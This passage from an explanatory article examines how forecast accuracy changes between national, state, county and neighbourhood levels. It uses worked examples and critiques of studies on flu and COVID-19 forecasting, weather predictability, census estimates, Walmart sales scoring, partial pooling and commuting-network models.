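Adding the two half-hours together reverses the ranking. The forecast with the misplaced peak now has no error, while the flat forecast is still 2.5 too low. Similarly, if a forecaster expects an outbreak in one county and it occurs in a neighboring county, her state forecast can be exactly right even though both county forecasts are badly wrong.

Better information about timing or location would reduce these errors, but the forecaster can also choose a score that suits the decision. An engineer choosing the size of a cable needs to know the height of the peak more than its exact time. Zhang and colleagues scored their flu model by the number of days between the simulated and reported peaks, so a late peak counted as a single error. Scoring this way doesn't solve the problem of small counts, because the date of the peak is largely due to chance in a community with one reported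 case a week.

### Why small weather features become unpredictable sooner

Weather adds a problem that count noise doesn't explain. A local forecast depends on small features such as thunderclouds, which change much faster than the large weather systems around them. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), argued that this limits forecasts of large features too:

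1. Observations miss features below a certain size, so every forecast starts with errors there.
2. Small features change quickly, so these errors soon become as large as the features themselves.
3. The errors then disturb slightly larger features, where they grow more slowly, and continue upward until they reach the largest ones.

Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features half the size of the largest ones to the largest, two days to spread from quarter-size features to half-size ones, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. The error will then reach the largest features in less than eight days, however small the feature where it begins. A denser observing network removes only the quickest steps, so each improvement gains less time than the one before. In the logistic map, each thousandfold reduction in the initial error gained another ten steps, without limit.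 Lorenz's better-known equations of 1963 can't produce the finite limit because, according to Physics Today, they don't describe how flows at different scales interact.

Lorenz calculated the average error at each scale for an atmosphere roughly as large and energetic as the Earth's. Cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest features for a few weeks. These limits exist only if energy doesn't fall too steeply as features get smaller, because otherwise errors in small features have little effect on larger ones.

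This condition is also the model's weakest point. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the main objection, which is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a "5/3" energy spectrum. Two-dimensional flow of this kind normally has less energy at small scales than that spectrum implies. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, add that the model leaves out important atmospheric processes, as Lorenz later acknowledged. They also trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a separate 1966 study that found errors doubled every five days.

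That doubling time came from models of large-scale circulation. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) notes that this time is only an upper limit for smaller structures, whose errors can double much faster. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use the growth rate of errors in a national weather map to judge how far ahead she can predict rain over one town.

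Errors also spread from large scales to small ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms in which the largest initial errors were at the largest scales. They suggest that such errors, rather than those that start in the smallest features, may often limit regional forecasts. If the forecast track of a storm is 100 km off, the forecast is wrong for every town along it, however well the model represents local clouds. Better observations of large features could therefore improve local forecasts too.

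Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead large-scale weather might be predictable. For 732 start times in 2020, they used the weather that actually followed to search for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecast from GraphCast, the machine-learned weather model described earlier. These starting conditions reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average. When they adjusted a smaller set of forecasts over a longer period, some accuracy remained at 33 days.

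No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the search used future observations. Part of the gain came from correcting for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. Their version of GraphCast divides the world into squares about 110 km wide at the equator, which is far too coarse to represent a thundercloud. The experiment therefore challenges the two-week limit for large features but doesn't test Lorenz's much shorter limits for small ones.

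### Are small places less predictable, or just noisier?

For flu and COVID-19, White and León measured how predictable each place's series was without using any forecasting model. Their measure splits a series into cycles of different lengths and calculates the share of the variance, $p_k$, that each contributes. For m cycle lengths, a simple version of the score is

$$\text{forecastability}=1-\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{m}p_k\ln p_k}{\ln m}$$

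A series scores 0% if every cycle length contributes equally, which makes it pure noise, and 100% if one cycle contributes everything. If two of four possible cycle lengths contribute half each, the score is 50%. Obermeier and colleagues used the same kind of score on energy data and found a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy of the two best models.

Forecastability rose with population across both California's counties and US states. For COVID-19 admissions in 2022–23, it ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the whole country. The combined forecast's average weighted interval score, on the logarithmic scale, was 0.26 for Idaho and 0.14 for the whole country (lower scores are better).

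Scores also varied for reasons other than population. California's statewide flu score ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18, and was higher in seasons with higher peaks. The state probably has too many admissions for count noise to explain this, so the shape of the season is a likelier reason.

Scores for the smallest places levelled off at about 10% for both diseases, which may simply be the score that this method gives to noise. White and León added up admissions over seven days, moved this window forward one day at a time, and analysed the daily changes in the total. Each change equals today's admissions minus those of a week earlier, so every day's count appears twice, seven days apart and with opposite signs. This creates a pattern even in pure noise, which in theory would score about 17%. Estimates from a short series can be lower, depending on how the software smooths them.

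The link with population was also much weaker when White and León used one value per week, as most flu forecasters do, and it was statistically significant in only one of four cases, COVID-19 in 2022–23.

White and León then repeated the analysis for the percentage of emergency department visits due to each disease, and the relationship with population was much less clear. It was significantly positive only for COVID-19 in 2023–24 and 2024–25, and for flu in 2022–23 it wasn't positive at all. They conclude that larger places probably score higher because adding up more data reduces noise, not because disease spreads differently there.

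Count noise could explain this contrast, but the contrast doesn't prove it. Turning a count into a percentage doesn't remove its noise. If 4 of 100 emergency visits are for flu, the typical chance error is still 49% of the expected share. The percentages may be smoother because emergency visits are more common than admissions. Suppose the expected weekly counts in a small state are 25 flu admissions and 400 flu emergency visits. Count noise is 20% for the admissions but only 5% for the visits, so a larger state would have a much smaller advantage in forecasting visits.

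Irregular reporting could produce the same contrast. If a hospital fails to send its data, the reported number of admissions falls, but the percentage of visits due to flu hardly changes because the hospital's visits are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The percentages were available only for states and the nation, so the test left out small counties, where count noise should matter most.

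Comparing the number of flu emergency visits with the percentage, at the same hospitals, would help separate these explanations. If the number of visits showed a strong link with population and the percentage didn't, reporting would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also isolate count noise by randomly keeping about one in 70 of California's admissions, which would leave roughly as many as in Wyoming. The epidemic's shape and the reporting pattern would stay the same, so any fall in forecastability would come from the smaller count.

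## How much accuracy is lost between state and county

The largest test of forecasts at several geographic levels comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from dozens of teams. Lopez and colleagues analysed 9.7 million of its forecasts, made between July 2020 and December 2021, of weekly reported cases one to four weeks ahead. Of these forecasts, 97% were for counties, although the paper's abstract describes them as state-level.

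| Level | Places | Sets of forecasts | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 1 | 22 | 5,136 |
| States, Washington D.C. and two territories | 53 | 23 | 280,132 |
| Counties | about 3,140 | 15 | 9,415,460 |

Eleven models made forecasts at all three levels, so Lopez and colleagues could compare accuracy across levels using the same models. They scored the forecasts by relative weighted interval score (WIS), with last week's count as the baseline.

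Most of the eleven sets, but no more than six, had better relative scores in larger places, improving from counties to states to the nation and from small counties to large ones. Three sets showed the reverse, and one showed no clear pattern. The Hub's main ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, had about the same relative WIS everywhere.

Many models did not beat the baseline even in large places. Eleven beat it for the nation, but only seven of 22 did for the states. The main ensemble and LNQ-ens1, a mixture of three machine-learning models that its team reweighted by hand each week, beat the baseline at every level. LANL-GrowthRate, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, beat it for the nation and the states but not in smaller counties.

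Coverage was poor at all levels. No model's 50% ranges contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level, and the lowest coverage for any model's 95% ranges was 23%. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% ranges contained at least 90% of outcomes at every level, but it stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, when other models' ranges often missed the outcome.

### Is the loss inevitable?

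A model's relative WIS can be worse in a small county than in a state even if it predicts the underlying epidemic equally well in both. Suppose cases are growing by 20% a week in a state with 10,000 expected cases next week and in a county with 25. Chance variation in the weekly count is about 1% for the state and 20% for the county. The table gives the approximate typical error of three forecasts that start from last week's reported count.

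| Forecast | State | County |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's count | 20% | 35% |
| Predict half of the growth | 10% | 30% |
| Project last week's growth forward | 2% | 49% |

The forecaster who predicts half of the growth judges the epidemic equally well in the state and the county. Yet her error is 50% of the baseline's in the state and 87% in the county, because chance variation in the counts adds as much error to her forecast as to the baseline's. This variation alone could produce the pattern that most teams showed.

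Count noise doesn't justify a score worse than the baseline's, however, because a forecaster can always submit the baseline itself and get a relative WIS of exactly 1. The method in the last row, projecting last week's growth, works very well for the state but does worse than the baseline in the county. Most of the apparent growth between two weekly county counts is noise, and the method carries it forward. The forecaster could avoid this loss by giving the latest change less weight in small places.

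The main ensemble's relative WIS stayed steady, which suggests that forecasts for smaller areas don't have to get worse relative to the baseline. Taking the median may have helped by limiting the influence of the models that reacted most strongly to noise. The ensemble may also have had only a small advantage over the baseline to lose. Either way, its error stayed at about the same fraction of the baseline's, so if the baseline was less accurate in small counties, the ensemble was too.

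Lopez and colleagues suspect that chance explains much of the link with population, but they also suggest that models could make better use of conditions in neighbouring counties and nearby cities. States close to each other tended to have similar relative scores, which may mean that the models did not capture some of the spread from one state to another.

Later work gives limited support to this idea. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026) tested models that use data from neighbouring areas to forecast COVID-19 cases a week ahead, both for US states and for 295 hospital referral regions, which are areas whose patients use the same major hospitals. At both levels, the best of these models failed to beat a forecast of no change. *Dimensional Balance Improves Large Scale Spatiotemporal Prediction Performance* (2026) reports that graph neural networks, which pass information between connected places, were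 much less accurate on 3,342 county-level units than on 51 state-level ones. The paper's own model held up better, but a paper that introduces a model isn't the most neutral test of it. Neighbouring data could still help if used in other ways, since these networks have to learn which connections matter from the same noisy counts.

None of this makes a state forecast a better guide to a particular county, as Kim and colleagues found for flu.

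### What else differs between the levels

Lopez and colleagues divided the counties into five equal groups by population, with boundaries at 8,908, 18,662, 36,742 and 93,230 people, because forecasts can look misleadingly accurate where there are almost no cases. A rate of 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people amounts to 2.5 cases a week in a county of 5,000 and about 47 in a county of 93,230.

Most of the detailed county results, including coverage over time, are for the 628 counties in the group with the largest populations. These counties range from about 93,000 people to roughly 10 million in Los Angeles County, and the biggest dominate any average of raw WIS. "County" in these results therefore mostly means large urban and suburban counties.

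Fifteen models covered the counties, compared with 23 for the states. Limiting the comparison to the eleven models that forecast everywhere removes this difference for individual models but not for the ensemble, which combined whatever forecasts teams submitted for each place. The ensemble had fewer forecasts to combine for counties, which makes its steady performance more impressive.

Reporting problems may also account for some of the loss. Lopez and colleagues removed weeks with revised counts and then weeks with unusual ones, and their main findings held both times. But they ran these checks on state data, and a late batch of reports distorts a county's count much more than a state's.

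The timing of a forecast often mattered more than the size of the place. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories, even one week ahead. In the last forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, the reported counts fell outside the 95% ranges for most places at every horizon. The ensemble's WIS that month was the highest of the whole period for the nation, the states and the large counties, so a planner would have gained very little accuracy by using a state forecast instead of a county one.

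Models generally predicted too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. The baseline, which never predicts a change, still beat most teams in those phases because its ranges were wider. The models' errors in these phases could also add to the apparent loss of accuracy from state to county, because counties often peak in different weeks, which tends to make a single county's wave steeper than the state's. Lopez and colleagues classified phases only for states, so their results can't show how much of the county loss comes from steeper waves.

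### A smaller area or a longer horizon?

Lopez and colleagues found that WIS and coverage were worse at four weeks than at one week for the nation, the states and the large counties. To compare that loss of accuracy with the loss from state to county, an evaluator needs errors that don't depend on the number of cases, measured at several horizons for both states and counties.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide such figures on a very small scale in *Spatial-Temporal Relationship Between Population Mobility and COVID-19 Outbreaks in South Carolina*. They forecast daily COVID-19 cases for South Carolina and its five counties with the most cases, using past cases and the daily number of Twitter users who travelled more than half a mile, and reported accuracy over the next 3, 7 and 14 days. The table subtracts their accuracy figures from 100% to give errors.

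| Place | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 1.3% | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| Average of the five counties | 20.9% | 21.4% | 29.4% |
| Best county | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Worst county | 31.0% | 31.7% | 39.7% |

The average county forecast had about 20 percentage points more error than the state forecast at 3 days and 11 points more at 14 days. Extending the horizon from 3 to 14 days added 17 points of error for the state and 8.5 for the counties. The average county forecast for the next 3 days was therefore slightly less accurate than the state forecast for the next 14. The gap between state and county narrowed at the longer horizon, as expected from the earlier example of count noise.

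These numbers are much too fragile to use as a general rule. They all come from a single forecast origin, 28 October 2020, during one rising wave. The five counties shared that wave, so they aren't independent tests, and they had the most cases in the state. Zeng and colleagues also chose how many days of past data each model used based on its error over only three days. Their choices ranged from 7 days for the state to 28 for Horry County.

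Luck probably explains much of the state's 98.7% accuracy. The accuracy figures appear to describe total cases over each period, so daily errors can cancel out. The forecast for the first three days missed by 42 cases out of about 3,200. Even a forecaster who knew the exact expected number would typically miss by about 57, the square root of 3,200. By day seven, the same model's error had grown to 9%. In Horry County, the total error rose only from 40 cases after three days to 45 after seven, so the percentage error fell from 31% to 14%.

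Random variation in case counts explains only part of the counties' errors. The three-day totals were between roughly 130 and 420 cases, so chance would typically cause errors of 5% to 9% if cases were independent. The errors in four of the five counties were considerably larger. Some of the remaining error may come from the travel data, because each county had fewer than 200 travelling Twitter users a day for most of the period, compared with about 1,000 in the whole state. The link between travel and cases was also weaker in every county than in the state, as we would expect if the county travel figures were noisier.

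Scores relative to a baseline can improve at longer horizons, as they did for COVID-19 deaths. *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* compared two county models with the Hub's baseline on 14 forecast dates. Both models beat the baseline on only 7 dates at the one-week horizon, but on at least 10 dates at every longer horizon.

In the example with 25 expected cases, the forecaster who predicts half of the growth has 87% of the baseline's error at one week. If the change over four weeks is four times as large and she still predicts half of it, her error is about 58% of the baseline's, because the change is now much larger than the count noise. For the state, her error is 50% of the baseline's at both horizons. A county model can therefore look poor against the baseline at one week and fairly good at four, even though its own error has grown, in this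 example from 30% to about 49%.

### Hospital forecasts for California counties

Many local health authorities in California had stressed the need for forecasts at the level where decisions are made, such as the county, because the pandemic was affecting parts of the state so differently. In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023) tested how well the available models had predicted the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in 55 of the 58 counties from February 2021 to February 2022. They compared four individual models, an ensemble and a baseline. To compare counties of different sizes, they divided each absolute error by the county's normal hospital capacity.

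The ensemble's typical error was larger and more variable in less populous counties at 7, 14 and 21 days. If White and colleagues used natural logarithms, their regression implies that error was about 16% lower for each additional million residents.

We can learn little about small counties from that slope. White and colleagues assumed that each extra resident has the same effect on error, so their regression predicts errors that differ by only about 1.5% between a county of 10,000 people and one of 100,000. If count noise were the only source of error, the smaller county's relative error would be about three times as large. A regression on the logarithm of population would have tested this better. The extremely small p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same counties appear day after day and forecasts on neighbouring days share most of their errors.

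The ensemble had fewer models to draw on in small counties, so they differed from large counties in more than population. COVID NearTerm, an autoregressive model from the University of California, San Francisco, outranked the ensemble and every other model when White and colleagues compared them on the same targets, but it made no forecasts for counties in the rural northern region. White and colleagues attribute part of the ensemble's worse performance in less populous counties to such gaps, but their results don't show how much.

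No single model was the most accurate in every county. A simple model that assumed steady exponential growth in cases ranked fourth overall but first in twelve counties. A model from Columbia University ranked last overall but did better than average in two small counties, Plumas and Inyo. With so few models and only one year of data, some of these local results are probably due to chance, so a county should be careful about choosing a model by its local record alone.

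Very small counts also caused problems here. An error of one patient is 4% of capacity in a county with 25 hospital beds, but 0.04% in a county with 2,500. A model can also easily be exactly right when a county has only one or two patients, which made some ratios between models' errors zero or infinite. White and colleagues therefore left seven counties with 25 beds or fewer out of the direct comparison of models.

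White and colleagues compared counties with each other but didn't score a statewide forecast. Their results support the idea that forecasts are less accurate in smaller places, but don't measure how much accuracy is lost between state and county. They also scored only each model's central forecast, so a wide range that correctly reflected the uncertainty in a small county didn't improve a model's score.

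### Population estimates

Population figures show a similar gap between states and counties, with far less count noise. Between censuses, the US Census Bureau estimates each area's population by taking the last census count, adding births, subtracting deaths and adjusting for migration. The estimates can then be checked against the next census. *A Preliminary Analysis of U.S. and State-Level Results From the 2020 Census* (Hartley, Perry and Rogers, 2021) lists the differences between the estimates and the census counts for every state, and the Census Bureau's *2020 Census Results Released Today Are Generally in Line With Expectations* gives the county results.

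| Difference between estimate and census | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| States within 2% | 46 of 50 (92%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Counties within 2% | 47.4% | 53.8% |

In 2020, 15.2% of counties differed by more than about 5%, while the largest difference for any state was New Jersey's 4.5%. (The 2010 county figure leaves out Puerto Rico, so the two years may not be strictly comparable.)

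These are estimates of the present, not forecasts. The Bureau had records of births, deaths and migration since the last census. Someone projecting the 2020 population in 2010 would have had to predict all three, so a projection should have larger errors for both states and counties, although the ratio of county to state error might be different.

The census isn't perfectly accurate either, particularly in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Evaluation Estimates* (2021) explains that analysts usually treat differences between the estimates and the census as errors in the estimates. Hartley and colleagues caution that a difference can come from errors in either one.

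Migration probably explains much of the extra county error. If a family moves between two counties in the same state and the move isn't recorded, the estimate for the old county is too high and the estimate for the new one is too low, but the state total is still right. Only unrecorded moves across the state border cause errors at both levels.

The gap in accuracy between levels varies, however. County estimates were more accurate in 2020 than in 2010, while state and national estimates were less accurate. Adding states together cancels errors only when they go in opposite directions. In 2020, the census counted more people than estimated in every Northeastern state, and the region's total was off by 3.0%, compared with 2.4% for its average state. In the West, errors went in both directions. Arizona's count was 3.3% below its estimate and Hawaii's was 3.2% above, but the regional total was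 off by only 0.04%.

### Retail sales from state to product

The M5 competition has much finer levels of aggregation than any disease dataset. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes how 5,507 teams forecast daily sales at Walmart for the next 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores across California, Texas and Wisconsin. The organisers scored forecasts at twelve levels, from total sales through states, stores and departments down to a single product in a single store.

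Teams submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 combinations of product and store, and the organisers added these up to get the other levels. The organisers' best benchmark likewise used exponential smoothing on every product in every store and summed the results. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat it. Poor accuracy for individual products therefore didn't prevent a competitive forecast of the total, because many of the errors cancelled.

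The overall ranking mostly reflects accuracy at the higher levels. Each of the twelve levels counted equally, so three quarters of a team's score came from the nine levels that contain only 154 of the 42,840 series. Five teams improved on the best benchmark by more than 20%, but much of that gain could have come from state, store and department totals.

A 2020 personal blog post, *kaggle m5 accuracy final blog*, reports that the winners' advantage was much smaller at the lower levels. The blog is a weak source for this, but the scoring formula makes the result easy to believe. For each series, the organisers divided the mean squared forecast error by the mean squared change from one day to the next in past sales, then took the square root:

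$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared forecast error}}{\text{mean squared daily change}}}$$

Suppose a product's daily sales in one store vary randomly around a steady mean, with variance σ². The best forecast is the mean, which has an expected squared error of σ². The change from one day to the next has a mean square of 2σ², because both days vary randomly. The score is the square root of the ratio of these two quantities, so even the best forecast scores √½, or 0.71, on average. A simple benchmark that averages the last ten days has an expected squared error of 1.1σ² and scores 0.74, so the best possible model can improve on it by only about 5%.

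A good model can beat the benchmark by much more on total sales, because they follow a strong weekly cycle that makes daily changes large but predictable. If sales typically change by 15% from one day to the next, a good model that misses by 5% scores 0.33 and a benchmark that misses by 8% scores 0.53, which makes the model 38% more accurate. The winners could therefore have been just as skilful at every level and still have had a smaller lead for single products.

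## Producing a county forecast: local data, state data or both

A county health department can use the state's forecast, make its own, or combine the two. Suppose a county of 100,000 people in a state of 5 million reported 300 flu cases two weeks ago and 350 last week. The state reported 10,000 cases last week and forecasts 10,500 for next week.

| Method | Calculation | County forecast |
|---|---|---|
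| Apply the state's rate per person | 210 cases per 100,000 people | 210 |
| Split the state total by recent cases | 3.5% of 10,500 | 368 |
| Fit a local model | 350 plus the county's latest growth of 17% | 408 |
| Share information across counties | 350 plus growth of 12%, between the county's rate and the average | 392 |
| Forecast every level and reconcile | Adjust all the forecasts until the counties add up to the state | Depends on the other counties |

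The first method does not account for the county already having 75% more cases per person than the state. Splitting the state total by population has the same problem and gives the same answer. Splitting the total by last week's cases is much better, and is equivalent to applying the state's expected 5% growth to the county's latest count.

Top-down forecasting splits a large area's forecast among the smaller areas within it, while bottom-up forecasting adds up the smaller areas' forecasts. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) points out that both methods use information from only one level and leave out what the other levels could add.

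### Local forecasts against unadjusted state forecasts

Kim and colleagues tested the simplest way to borrow a state forecast, which is to use it unchanged for a local area. For each of the 173 health service areas described earlier, they compared the state's forecast of flu's share of emergency visits with a forecast from the area's own data, over three flu seasons from 2022 to 2025. Both forecasts used the same method, which adds together many small decision trees to predict each percentile.

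| Result | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cut in WIS from local data | 39.2% | 19.6% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Average cut in absolute error from local data | 29.0% | 11.8% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Areas where the local forecast had the lower absolute error | 96.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Coverage of local 95% ranges | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Coverage of state 95% ranges | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

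By week four, the local forecast's median was closer to the outcome than the state forecast's in barely more than half of the areas. Local data still improved the WIS, because the state's ranges were too narrow for individual areas. They reflect uncertainty about the state as a whole, but not how far one area may differ from it.

A local area can be harder to forecast than its state even when a local forecast is more accurate there than the state forecast. Suppose flu accounts for 6% of emergency visits in the state next week and 4% in one area. A state forecast of 6.2% is off by 0.2 percentage points for the state but by 2.2 points for the area. A local forecast of 4.7% is off by 0.7 points, which is more than the state forecast's error for the state but about a third of its error for the area.

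The gap between an area and its state also explains why the local forecasts' advantage shrank at longer horizons. The gap adds error to the borrowed forecast from the first week, while uncertainty about the future adds error to both forecasts and grows with the horizon. Between one and four weeks ahead, mean absolute error rose from 0.60 to 1.39 points for the local forecasts and from 0.91 to 1.44 points for the borrowed ones.

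Local data helped most in areas that made up a small share of their state's population, especially urban ones, and in states with many metropolitan areas. Some local peaks came more than five weeks before or after the state's, and some were up to 2.8 times as high. An area that contains most of its state's population can't differ nearly as much from the state as a whole.

Kim and colleagues didn't adjust the state forecasts to local levels, which gave the local forecasts an unfair advantage. If flu now accounts for 3% of visits in an area and 5% statewide, and the state forecast is 6%, a sensible official would expect the local share to grow by a fifth too, and predict 3.6%. The unadjusted method predicts 6%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that officials may make such adjustments. They found a similar local advantage with a baseline that predicts no change. This suggests that much of the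 benefit came from knowing the area's current level, which an adjusted state forecast would also use.

They broke the rule about forecast origins by training on later data. To forecast the 2022–23 season, for example, they trained the model on the two seasons that followed it. Both forecasts had this advantage, so it probably distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts their errors. A forecaster working at the time might not have achieved errors as low. The areas also all covered the same three seasons, so the modest gain at four weeks could easily change in a different season.

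The forecasts were also less local than the paper's title suggests. Kim and colleagues trained a single model on data from all the areas and states together, then gave it each area's recent figures. Their result supports using local data, but it isn't evidence for fitting a separate model to every county. It also can't show whether a small county's forecast should rely on the county's own figures, because they left out areas with fewer than 250,000 people, partly because the data there were noisy.

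### Splitting a state forecast among its counties

*Globally local* (Gopalakrishnan, Pethe and colleagues, 2021), a COVID-19 study by IBM and Tampa General Hospital in Florida, found a much larger advantage for local models. The hospital also funded the study. The researchers used a compartment model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and fitted it separately to US states, counties and clusters of counties, using data up to early August 2020. They then divided the state and cluster forecasts among the counties by population. The table gives the error of these divided forecasts as a multiple of the county models' error.

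| Forecast divided among counties | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, from the state | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Cases, from a county cluster | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Deaths, from the state | 20.6 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Deaths, from a county cluster | 8.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The 20-fold difference for deaths is due more to splitting state forecasts among counties by population than to the state models themselves. The forecasts were for cumulative deaths, most of which had already happened. Suppose a county has 2% of its state's population but 100 of the state's 2,000 deaths so far, and a week later the totals are 103 and 2,050. A local forecast of 102 is off by 1%. Even a perfect state forecast, split by population, gives the county 41 deaths, which is fewer than it has already had and is off by 60%. Splitting the same state forecast by each county's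 share of past deaths gives 102.5.

The multiples for cases are probably too high for the same reason, but by less. In New York State, dividing by population produced about seven times as many cases as the county model. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues didn't test a split by recent cases, so their results don't show how much a county model adds to a sensible top-down forecast.

In the same study, adding up the county forecasts predicted state cases with about 30% less error than modelling the state directly, and adding up forecasts for county clusters did equally well. For deaths, all three methods were about equally accurate for the first two weeks. Part of the advantage for cases may come from how the study's automatic system handled bad data. In California and Washington, the state forecasts became inaccurate after a large spike in the reported numbers, while the cluster forecasts did not.

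Tampa General used the county forecasts to plan for the summer wave of 2020. The hospital continued planned surgery and decided not to build a 40-bed overflow unit, and the county never ran out of intensive care beds during the wave. The forecasts of all intensive care patients had an average error of 5.9%. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues multiply this by 3.3 to estimate that a state model would have had an error of almost 20%. That isn't a useful estimate for Tampa, because the 5.9% also covers patients without COVID-19, whom the hospital predicted from a seven-day average, and the 3.3 is a national average for forecasts of cases.

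### Local cases with state parameters

A forecaster can also use local data for some parts of a model and state data for others. Mokhtari, Mineo and colleagues (2021) did this for three places in Virginia in *A multi-method approach to modeling COVID-19 disease dynamics in the United States*. Both versions of their model estimated each place's transmission rate from its own cases. One version took the other parameters, such as how long infections lasted and how many went unreported, from a fit to the whole state, while the other took them from a fit to each place. The table gives the error in cumulative cases four weeks after the training data ended on 31 October 2020.

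| Place | Parameters fitted to the state | Parameters fitted to the place |
|---|---|---|
| Richmond City | −11.3% | −6.9% |
| Montgomery County | −15.4% | −7.8% |
| Norfolk City | −8.4% | −4.0% |

Local fitting cut the errors by 39% to 52%, even though the state version already used local transmission rates. But three places and one forecast origin are very little evidence. All six forecasts were too low during a rising wave, so any change that raised them would have looked like an improvement.

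Cumulative totals also make the errors look small. The model's statewide four-week error for Virginia was 9.9%, or about 22,000 cases, while the state added about 29,000 in the last two of those weeks. A hospital preparing for new patients would have found the forecast much less accurate than the percentage implies.

### Partial pooling

Fitting every county separately gives noisy estimates, and giving every county the same parameters ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each county's estimate moves towards the average of a group, and moves further when the county's own data are noisier. For a growth rate, the formula is

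$$\hat g_i=w_i\,g_i+(1-w_i)\,\bar g,\qquad w_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth rate estimated from county i's own data, and $v_i$ is the variance of its estimation error. The average growth rate of the group is $\bar g$, and τ² is the variance of the true growth rates across counties.

In the county that went from 300 cases to 350, growth was 0.154 on the log scale. If cases are independent, chance variation gives this estimate a variance of about 1/300 + 1/350 = 0.0062. Suppose the average growth rate is 0.049, or 5%, and true rates typically differ from it by 0.1, so τ² is 0.01. The county's own data then get a weight of 0.62, and the pooled growth rate is 0.114, or 12%. Applying that rate to 350 cases gives the forecast of 392 in the first table.

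A county that went from 30 cases to 35 has the same apparent growth, but its data get a weight of only 0.14. Its pooled growth rate is 6.5%, which gives a forecast of 37 cases. The table shows the typical error in the growth rate under each approach.

| County's latest count | Own data only | Group average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| 35 | 0.249 | 0.100 | 0.093 |

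For the small county, nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from ignoring its own apparent growth. Partial pooling is little more accurate there than the group average, but it doesn't require the forecaster to decide in advance which counties are too small for their own growth estimates to be trusted.

She has to estimate τ², and one way is to subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed growth rates. If the observed rates in 60 counties have a variance of 0.03 and chance accounts for 0.02, her estimate of τ² is 0.01. When cases come in clusters, chance accounts for more of the variance than the simple formula implies, so she would overestimate τ² and give small counties' own data too much weight.

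Partial pooling also does badly for a county that really is unusual. If an outbreak in a small college town grows at 0.4 a week when students return, the weights above would typically reduce the estimate to about 0.1. Pooling the town with other college towns would work better than pooling it with its rural neighbours. Kim and colleagues note that hierarchical models, the usual tool for partial pooling, have produced short-term forecasts of flu admissions for parts of England.

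### Linking areas through travel

A county's forecast can use current data from other counties as well as shared parameters. If flu is rising in one place, commuters may soon carry it to the next. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, tested whether modelling this spread improves forecasts. They modelled the city's five boroughs, and then its 42 neighbourhoods of about 200,000 people each, both as isolated areas and as a network linked by estimated commuting. Each week they adjusted the models to match the latest emergency department data.

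They counted a forecast of an outbreak's start as accurate if it was within a week of the truth, a forecast of its duration if it was within two weeks, and a forecast of its cumulative size if it was within 20%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the links added or removed, averaged over forecasts made before and after the predicted event.

| Forecast | Boroughs, ordinary seasons | Boroughs, 2009 pandemic | Neighbourhoods, ordinary seasons | Neighbourhoods, 2009 pandemic |
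|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +2.4 | +0.9 | +7.4 | −2.5 |
| Duration | −3.6 | +8.3 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Cumulative size | −5.4 | +14 | −2.9 | −1.6 |

Over all seven outbreaks, the links generally improved forecasts for boroughs and worsened them for neighbourhoods. But the borough gains in forecasting duration and size came entirely from the two waves of the 2009 pandemic. In ordinary seasons, the links made duration and size forecasts worse at both levels and improved only predictions of when an outbreak would start.

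That pattern makes sense, since a place with no flu has to get its first cases from somewhere else. Once an outbreak is under way, most people catch flu locally, so figures from elsewhere add less information. Yang and colleagues suggest that the neighbourhood network also spread noise from one area's data into another's forecast. When they replaced the weekly figures with three- or five-week averages, the linked forecasts came closer to matching the isolated ones. Neighbourhoods may also differ in ways that commuting doesn't explain, such as their residents' ages or how readily people go to an emergency department.

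A county forecaster could therefore use data from nearby places as an early warning, then give that data less weight once local cases start rising quickly. But seven outbreaks in one very dense city are weak evidence for rural counties, where people may travel further for work and hospital care.

### Making the state and county forecasts agree

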